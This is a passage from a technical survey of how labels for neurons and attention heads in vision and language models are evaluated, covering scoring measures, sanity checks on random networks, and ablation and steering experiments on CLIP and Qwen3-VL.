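Scoring a label requires two lists of numbers. One records how active the neuron is on each input, and the other records whether the label's concept is present in that input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 earlier evaluation methods fit this description, although they look very different. The methods get the second list from different sources, such as annotated images, paid raters or a language model. They also use different measures to compare the two lists, which can be tested separately from the source.

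Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. (Some papers use the two names the other way round.)

Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 100,000 images, and these are exactly the images of otters. Another 50 images show beavers. The label "otters or beavers" is then twice as broad as it should be. All the images that activate the neuron fit the label, so recall is 1. Only half of the images that fit the label activate the neuron, so precision is 0.5. The overlap (IoU) is 50 images out of 100, also 0.5. Someone who looked only at recall would consider this label as good as "otters".

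The table also includes the opposite mistake, in which half of the otter images lose their label, and three other measures. Accuracy is the share of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, or where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. The difference in means is the neuron's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the rest, where an active neuron counts as 1 and an inactive one as 0.

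| Measure | Exact label | Twice as broad | Half the labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.99975 |
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99975 |

Either mistake barely changes accuracy, because nearly all of the images contain neither animal and leave the neuron inactive. The difference in means shows that the broad label is wrong, but not that the narrow one is, because the 25 otter images that lost their label still activate the neuron but have little effect when averaged with almost 100,000 others.

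### Removing correct labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into general tests. The missing labels test removes each correct concept label with probability one half. The extra labels test gives false labels to random inputs until the concept appears about twice as common as it is. The score should fall in both cases, and to pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

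Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC. The F1 score is an average of precision and recall that always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, and AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons under some of the measures.

| Measure | Labels missing | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
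| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on inputs that activate the neuron and the accuracy on inputs that do not. Top-and-random correlation, a common choice for language models, uses half inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and half random inputs, so it behaves more like recall. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that scores were significantly lower with random inputs alone, although the learned features still scored higher than the baselines.

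Most of the failures have the same cause as in the otter example. Nearly every measure detects the change when a concept is common, but the failing measures' scores barely change when the concept is rare. This is a serious problem in practice because many neurons and learned features are rarely active.

These results support some labelling methods more than others. Network Dissection and the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas use IoU, which passes. The result for WPMI, which is related to the rule in CLIP-Dissect, was inconclusive because it depended on the settings. Sen Sarma and colleagues applied their 80% threshold for accepting a label only to precision.

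Precision is a particularly poor guide to whether a component has one role. If a neuron responds to every image of an otter and also to images of bridges, the label "otters" gets a precision of 1 even though it omits bridges. Recall would reveal the omission, because many of the images that activate the neuron contain no otter.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. La Rosa and Gilpin's network for birds received the label "pool table" with a high IoU, and no choice of measure could have corrected for the wrong kind of probe images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tried the measures on neurons with a known concept, mostly output neurons that stand for a class. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67. They caution that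 output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

### Asking people about all activations

In most studies that use human judgement to check labels, people see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and rate how well the label fits them. This measures recall, so raters will approve "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. They also never see the images that activate the neuron more weakly, which may have nothing to do with the label.

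Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, designed a study to estimate the correlation over all images instead. This is difficult because the probe data were the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and paying three people to check each image for one label would cost about $600.

To reduce the number of images people had to rate, the researchers first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict which images contain the concept. They then showed raters mostly images that were likely to have a large effect on the correlation, based on this prediction and the neuron's activation, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer images than an equally accurate random sample.

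The second step corrected for rater mistakes, which made up about 13% of answers. For a concept that appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. Bayes' rule corrects for this by accounting for how rare the concept is. If an image has a 1% prior probability of showing the concept, one "yes" raises that probability to only about 6%, and a second "yes" raises it to 31%. In the main version, the prior came from SigLIP's guess for each image, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

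The final study covered labels from five methods for 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, or 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Two raters judged 90 images for each pair, at a total cost of $720.

| Method | How it chooses a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | Best fit to all activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP scores on the strongest activations | 0.16 |
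| MAIA | A language model that can run its own tests on images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Class label that the neuron separates best | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model that describes the top images | 0.12 |

The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, even though they can write any phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes labels too specific, and partly to uneven quality across neurons. This also suggests that a limited set of candidate labels is not always the main obstacle.

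The ranking deserves some caution. Linear explanations choose labels to fit the whole range of activations, which is also what the study measures. They also relied on SigLIP, which the study used to help choose images and to supply the prior. Two of the study's researchers had developed both top methods. When the study used a fixed prior of 1% for every image, linear explanations still came first in both networks, but their lead was less than twice the standard errors.

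The low scores matter more for the question of whether components have roles. A correlation of 0.19 means that the best method's label accounts for only about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Some of the shortfall comes from raters' mistakes. Combining several concepts helps, but in a separate automated test even weighted sums of concepts had an average correlation of no more than about 0.35 in the newer of the two networks, or 12% of the variance. A neuron could score this low because the right description is missing, because it has several roles or because it has none. The result doesn't favour any of these explanations, but it does show that a plausible label usually leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

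### Testing labels on generated images

When a method can write any phrase, there are seldom annotated images to test the phrase on. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed generating them:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and produce a set of images.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's activation on each.
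3. Compare the two sets of activations.

One score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation on the control images. The other, AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image does. It is 0.5 if images generated from the label activate the neuron no differently from control images, and 1 if every generated image activates it more than every control image does.

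The procedure was tested on output neurons. For the network ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 with the name of the correct class and 0.47 with the name of a random class. For DenseNet161, it was 0.99 and 0.44. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. The score therefore depends on the label, at least when the alternative is completely wrong. When the procedure was applied to existing labelling methods, labels in lower layers generally scored worse than labels in higher layers.

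However, a random class is easy to beat. Both scores in *CoSy* failed the missing labels test. This form of AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons, and the difference in means fell for 60%. If a neuron responded to both otters and bridges, generated images of otters would activate it more than nearly all control photographs, because few of those contain a bridge. The label "otters" would therefore get an AUC close to 1 despite omitting bridges.

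The reason for using such tolerant measures is that some control photographs contain the concept even though nobody has labelled them, and a stricter measure would count these against a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this but recommend adding a second check, which can combine precision measured on generated inputs with recall measured on real ones. Huang and colleagues, whose work they cite, did this for language models in 2023.

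*LINE* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method for vision models, still includes the benchmark among its evaluations. Like the benchmark, LINE uses generated images of concepts, so the method and the test could share weaknesses. For example, if generated pictures of otters nearly always showed blue water, a neuron that responds to blue water could be labelled "otters" and then pass the test. Testing the label on real photographs would help to rule this out.

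### Networks that have learned nothing

A correct label can still mislead readers about what training did. If labels for a network with random weights score as well as labels for a trained network, high scores are not evidence that training gave components a role.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and labelled the learned features. The first random version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

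For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a label based on texts that activated the feature. The language model then received other texts with certain words highlighted and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

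In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random tokens stayed close to chance. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving exact values. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

Many features in the random versions responded to a single word. In the version from before training, one feature in layer 12 was active on "trainers" and one in layer 4 on "papers". A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. The label can therefore describe the feature correctly, even though the property it describes comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

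Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained model and the random versions that the average score did not show. They measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and this spread increased in later layers of the trained model but not of the random versions. Some features in the trained model had both a wide spread and a high score, which suggests that they represent something more abstract than a word.

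Poor labels may also score well. One feature in a random version was active on the letters "lat" in all its top examples, but its label started with "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits much of any text. The researchers used AUC to compare the language model's judgements with the real activations, and this use of AUC failed the extra labels test.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title emphasizes the scores, and the paper says that autoencoders may still learn more from trained models than from random ones. It recommends comparing with random networks as a routine check.

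In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and instead fixed either the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder at random values. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

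With the milder version, labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the labels of a fully trained autoencoder's features. The score is the share of 100 texts for which a language model, given the label, correctly predicted whether the feature was active. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

The milder version is less random than it sounds, because each direction still has plenty of room to learn something. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have one of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The drop with a random encoder suggests that the score depends mainly on what activates a feature. If so, a feature can have a good label for its inputs while it writes in a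 largely arbitrary direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders would recover them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the pieces a network uses. The same caution applies to weighted sums of concepts that reconstruct a head's directions well.

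Automated scores vary between components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar test to 100 random neurons from each of several language models. Neurons in a model that allows only a few to be active at once scored 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and those in a small ordinary model scored 0.565. The labelling procedure was the same each time, so the large differences must come from the neurons. The scores also suggest that most neurons in ordinary language models are hard to label.

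Even the score of 0.866 needs careful interpretation, because half of the test texts activated the neuron. If a neuron were active on 1% of texts, and a label with this score led to mistakes equally often on active and inactive texts, only about 6% of the texts selected using the label would activate the neuron. Such scores are more useful for comparing models than for confirming a particular label.

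### Applying the checks to attention heads

All these results concern neurons or learned features. Oikarinen and colleagues exclude attention heads because their framework needs one number per input and a head produces a vector.

The argument about recall still applies. A description that is too broad could pass the image check that Gandelsman and colleagues ran on three random heads. A better test would be to take the dot product of the head's output with the description for each image and correlate it with the presence of the concept. For L22.H8 and the letter V, that would require knowing which images contain a V. This would test only one description at a time, though, so a good score for "V" would not establish that "letters" is right for the whole head.

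Generated images could help interpret mixed lists like the one for L21.H4. One could generate pictures for each of the head's five descriptions and measure its output along each description. If only the dog pictures produced a clear response, the other four descriptions would probably be by-products of TextSpan's later rounds. If all five sets did, the head would be more likely to have several functions. Testing pictures that contain both dogs and bridges would also show whether the responses add up.

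The results for random language models are harder to transfer to image encoders. A random language model passes on the identity of words, which people can already read. Image patches can't be read in this way, and a random image encoder would have no learned connection to CLIP's text encoder. It would therefore probably produce few clear lists, but this needs testing. The original study used random vectors in place of the candidate sentences, not in place of the network's weights.

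A direct control would be to run TextSpan on a copy of CLIP whose image encoder has random weights and count the heads that pass the strict rule for a single theme. At least 16 of 64 pass in the trained model. If almost none passed in the random copy, the clear labels would be good evidence of something that training produced. The count would be less informative about L21.H4, because a random head would probably get a mixed list too. For that head, it would be more useful to compare the share of variance that its first description explains with the same share in random heads. A much larger share would suggest that the head has some structure that isn't clear from the list.

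## Does a label predict what happens when the component is changed?

A label can match everything a component does in an unchanged network and still predict poorly what happens when someone changes that component. If L21.H11 is a head for places, removing its output should make CLIP less sensitive to where a photograph was taken, without affecting most of its other abilities.

### Removing the location heads

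Gandelsman and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind on Waterbirds, a dataset designed to mislead image classifiers. It combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds from other photographs, so some waterbirds appear on land and some landbirds on water. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on these mismatched images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four combinations of bird and background.

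The researchers mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head they had classified by hand as "geolocation" or "image-location". They did not train the model further. As a control, they removed 10 random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Model | Intact | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | Total gain | Gain over best random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
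| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

In ViT-L, the best random removal gave 10 of the 25.2 points, so we can credit the labels with the other 15.2, or 60% of the gain. The labels account for 44% of the gain in ViT-B and all of it in ViT-H, where even the best random removal didn't help.

Comparing against the best of five random removals probably makes these shares too low, because an average random removal would have done worse. But Gandelsman and colleagues don't say how many location heads they removed. If they removed many more than 10, the control was too weak, and part of the gain credited to the labels could come from removing more heads.

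### Where the accuracy changed

The label also predicts which images should benefit. Suppose that CLIP chooses "landbird" when a score is positive and "waterbird" when it is negative. For a landbird on water, the bird adds 2 and the background subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. If we replace the background's contribution with an average of 0, the total becomes 2 and the answer is right. For a waterbird on water that looks like a landbird, the bird adds 1 and the background subtracts 3, so the total is −2 and the answer is right. The same replacement changes the total to 1, which makes the answer wrong. Accuracy should therefore rise on mismatched images and stay the same or fall slightly on matching ones.

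| Group | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

All six accuracy figures for mismatched images rose, and four of the six for matching images fell. This pattern is better evidence for the labels than worst-group accuracy alone, because general damage to the model would not produce it. Worst-group accuracy also understates the effect in ViT-H, where the gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water shrank from 25.4 points to 10.1, but the worst group, waterbirds on land, improved by only 6.1 points.

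The background still mattered afterwards. In ViT-L, landbirds on water remained 22 points behind landbirds on land, compared with 47.1 before. Either the researchers missed some location heads, or heads with other labels also carry information about the background.

### Editing a finished sum

The ablation changed only the location heads' terms in the final sum. A location head in layer 21 still passed its original output to layers 22 and 23, which could use it to add location information of their own.

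The ablation removes the same vectors that TextSpan describes, so the experiment is closely related to the labelling method. Its success shows that the labels hold for a new set of images and that the location vectors affect classification. The experiment doesn't show how the heads affect later layers, and Gandelsman and colleagues list these indirect effects as a limitation.

One could test this by replacing a head's output while the network is running, so that later layers respond to the change. The gain on Waterbirds might then be larger if later heads build on the location heads' output, or smaller if other heads compensate for the loss.

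### Following a neuron through later heads

The 2024 follow-up by Gandelsman and colleagues goes one step beyond direct effects. Its second-order effect adds up everything that a neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads:

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \bigl(p_i(I)\,a_i^{\,l',h}(I)\bigr)\,\bigl(P\,W_{VO}^{\,l',h}\,w_n\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $i$ of image $I$, and $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron writes. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ gives token $i$ the attention weight $a_i^{\,l',h}$ and transforms what it reads with its value-output matrix $W_{VO}^{\,l',h}$. The first bracket depends on the image and gives the amount of the neuron's contribution through that head, while the second depends only on the network's weights and gives the direction.

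In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, the neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with an average on all the images where the effect was small, but it dropped significantly when they did so only on the 100 images where the effect was largest.

Each neuron's effect also lay roughly along one direction in the space where CLIP represents both images and text. Keeping only this direction for every neuron in a layer barely reduced accuracy. A neuron's label therefore has to describe only one direction, which is much easier than describing all the outputs of an attention head.

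Even so, many of the labels mixed different concepts. For example, the descriptions with the largest weights for neuron 2914 include a stretch limousine and a suit with pinstripes, and the single words with the largest weights include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". The images on which this neuron had its largest effect show both cars and boats.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. If the same neurons write towards both "deer" and an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP classify the dog as a deer. They chose the 100 neurons most relevant to telling two classes apart and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' labels. A language model then described scenes that combined these words with the true class, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed any image that showed the wrong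 class or did not show the true one.

| Images of | CLIP chooses | Words from neuron labels | Words from indirect effects | Words similar to the class difference | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

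The figures are the average number of images, out of 100, that fooled CLIP. The labels did better than every alternative for all five pairs, although for birds and frogs the difference from similar words is small compared with the variation between runs. Most images didn't fool CLIP, so the labels identify a real weakness but don't predict individual errors well. The attack depends on neurons whose labels list several unrelated concepts, so a mixed list can be informative about behaviour even when it doesn't suggest a single role.

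### What the second-order measure leaves out

The calculation keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so it ignores any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend, through their queries and keys. It also ignores interactions between neurons. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues note that a neuron that writes towards "dog" may stay inactive when another neuron writes towards "frog", which would weaken an attack that relies on the first neuron.

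Like the Waterbirds experiment, second-order ablation edits a finished computation, so it leaves out self-repair. A neuron's full indirect effect includes self-repair and is harder to label. The first principal component explained 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effect but only 11.0% in its full indirect effect. A short label can therefore describe what a neuron contributed well but still predict poorly what changing the neuron will do.

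The results also vary with the model. In a ViT-L model trained on LAION data, removing second-order effects reduced accuracy less, and the reduction was spread over more layers. The other properties were similar.

### Do consistent labels mark important heads?

*Pruning the Paradox* tests whether the heads with the clearest labels are also the ones CLIP depends on. ChatGPT names each head from its five TextSpan descriptions, as in the study by Madasu and colleagues. Three other language models then judge whether each description fits the name. The head's Concept Consistency Score, from 0 to 5, is the number of descriptions that all three agree fit. Heads that score 5 are "high" and heads that score 0 or 1 are "low". One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions from three models by hand and agreed closely with the language models' judgements.

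A high score doesn't guarantee that a head has a specific role, because the name can be vague. In the LAION-trained ViT-L-14, head L21.H5 scores 5 under the name "Descriptive", which would fit almost any list of descriptions. The five that Gandelsman and colleagues published for this head include an inquisitive facial expression, typographic patterns and a reflective landscape.

To measure the importance of the chosen heads, the researchers disabled them in six CLIP models by setting their attention weights to zero. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the number of heads with each score, calculated from the published shares.

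| Model | High / low heads | Intact | Without high heads | Without low heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 65.08% | 56.07% | 62.39% |
| B/32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 54.95% | 53.14% | 53.72% |
| B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% |
| B/16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% |
| L/14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% |

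Removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy more in every model, but there were also more of them. In the B/16 model trained on LAION, accuracy fell by 0.87 points per high-scoring head and 0.74 per low-scoring head, a small difference. On the simpler CIFAR-10, the same model's accuracy fell from 82.82% to 75.38% without its 6 low-scoring heads, but only to 78.91% without its 13 high-scoring ones.

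For a better comparison, the researchers removed an equal number of heads chosen at random from those without high scores, and averaged the results over five draws. Removing the high-scoring heads consistently did more damage, so the score carries some information about a head's importance.

The position of the heads could explain part of this. In the four smaller models, 20 of the 42 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, which has only a quarter of the heads the study scored. Other heads might matter just as much if they were equally close to the output. The study describes its random control as matching the number of heads but doesn't mention layers.

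Showing that a head matters is also a weaker test of its label than showing that it matters for the tasks the label implies. A head labelled "locations" should matter for recognising places and much less for recognising animals. The study's best evidence that a label predicts the result of an intervention comes from Country-211, where the task is to name the country where someone took a photograph. In a B/16 model, removing only the high-scoring location heads lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Removing all 10 high-scoring heads lowered it to 10.72%, so the location heads account for nearly three quarters of that loss.

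Object labels were less predictive. Removing object heads from a B/32 model lowered accuracy on a general classification task from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.02% and removing colour heads lowered it to 87.22%. The effects were even smaller in the larger models. Removing a third of the late heads from the LAION-trained L/14 lowered its CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 3.3 points, which suggests that other parts of the model can do much of what those heads do.

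### Pruning and social bias

The researchers also measured bias by matching photographs of people to neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist". Their measure, MaxSkew, rises when one group is over-represented among the photographs that best match a prompt. On FairFace, a collection of faces, removing high-scoring heads reduced the skew in 11 of 12 comparisons across the six models. The largest fall was for race in OpenAI's B/16 model, from 64.61 to 55.55. The exception was race in OpenAI's L/14 model, where the skew rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75.

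*Pruning the Paradox* concludes that the same heads drive both CLIP's performance and its social biases. The evidence about bias is weaker, because the published bias results have no control with random or low-scoring heads. Damage to the model could reduce skew by making it match faces to occupations less reliably, since a model that matched them at random would show little skew. OpenAI's B/16 model, which had the largest fall in race skew, also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100.

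In the Waterbirds experiment, the researchers removed the heads whose labels named the feature that misled the model. Here, a head qualified for removal if its descriptions agreed with each other, regardless of their subject. Lower bias after pruning is therefore weak evidence about whether "colours" or "locations" is the right label for any particular head.

### Steering a model's description of an image

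Researchers can also force heads to do something different and see whether the output changes to match. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. They looked for heads that attend to the part of the image the model is currently describing. The label "gaze head" names an operation because they identified the heads by where they attended, whereas TextSpan matches head outputs with sentences.

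They showed the model comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always attends to the first panel can score at most one sixth, while a head that puts all its attention on the right panel each time scores 1.

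Gandikota and Bau took the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152. They asked the model about the main event in a new strip and made these heads attend to one chosen panel by changing their attention scores before the softmax. They left the heads' attention to text unchanged. They intervened while the model was running, so later layers received the changed outputs.

| Heads redirected | Answers about the chosen panel |
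|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. Redirecting every head left the model unable to write a sensible answer. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing, its descriptions followed closely. The model still numbered the panels "1, 2, 3" regardless of which one it was describing, so the numbering seems to depend on something else.

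The heads also worked on ordinary photographs, where steering them to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The same procedure found effective heads in the three other Qwen3-VL sizes and in three other model families, with peak accuracies between 62.7% and 72.9%. It worked poorly in two LLaVA models (39.0% and 35.3%) and failed in Bunny-3B (8.3%). These three models keep their image encoder fixed while they learn to answer questions, which Gandikota and Bau suggest may explain the weaker results.

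This is a strong result for the label, since the label predicts a specific change in the output on new images. But the 100 gaze heads aren't the only set that works. Two earlier criteria, based on how much or how narrowly a head attends to an image, selected sets that steered answers with 69.0% and 60.2% accuracy. These sets shared only 43 and 26 heads with the gaze heads. A control set drawn from the half of heads with the lowest gaze scores reached 38.6%, so the low figure for random heads depends partly on where the researchers drew them from.

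### When a useful handle is not a complete account

A follow-up study, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), shows that a successful intervention can leave out a lot. The researchers gave the same model strips in which each panel contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" To redirect a head, they copied its query vector from a run in which the answer was in a different panel.

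They selected 32 heads by the effect of this change instead of by attention. Redirecting these 32 moved the answer to the other panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 original gaze heads. Twenty-three of the 32 were among the original 100. Selecting by attention had therefore identified many of the right heads, along with many that weren't needed for this task.

The 32 heads were nearly enough for reading the image. When the researchers hid the image from everything except the question token that names the shape and these heads at the point where the model answers, the model still gave the right letter 95.1% of the time. But when they hid it only from the 32 heads, 88.2% of the answers stayed correct, because tokens between the name of the shape and the answer had also read the letter. When they also hid it from those tokens, only 2.6% stayed correct. "These heads read the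 letter" is therefore a correct description, but it doesn't imply that the model needs them to read it.

The heads' response also depends on what the model has already written. When several panels matched the question and the model had to list all the letters, redirecting the heads to a panel not yet listed moved the answer there in 88.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a panel already listed. A label such as "reads the panel that its query points to" omits this condition, which comes from how the rest of the model tracks its progress.

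Gandikota and colleagues place the gaze heads near the end of a process with several steps. Earlier heads match the shape named in the question to a panel, and others carry the panel's position to the point where the answer begins. The gaze heads then retrieve what is in the panel, and later components turn it into a word in the language of the question. Researchers can steer the model through the gaze heads without knowing any of the other steps, just as they can reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds without knowing what location heads do for later layers.

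A component can be used to steer a model if it has even one route to the output that works under the conditions of use, but predicting what the model can still do without that component also requires knowing the other routes to the output. A successful intervention can therefore support a label such as "location head" without showing that the labelled heads contain all of CLIP's information about location.
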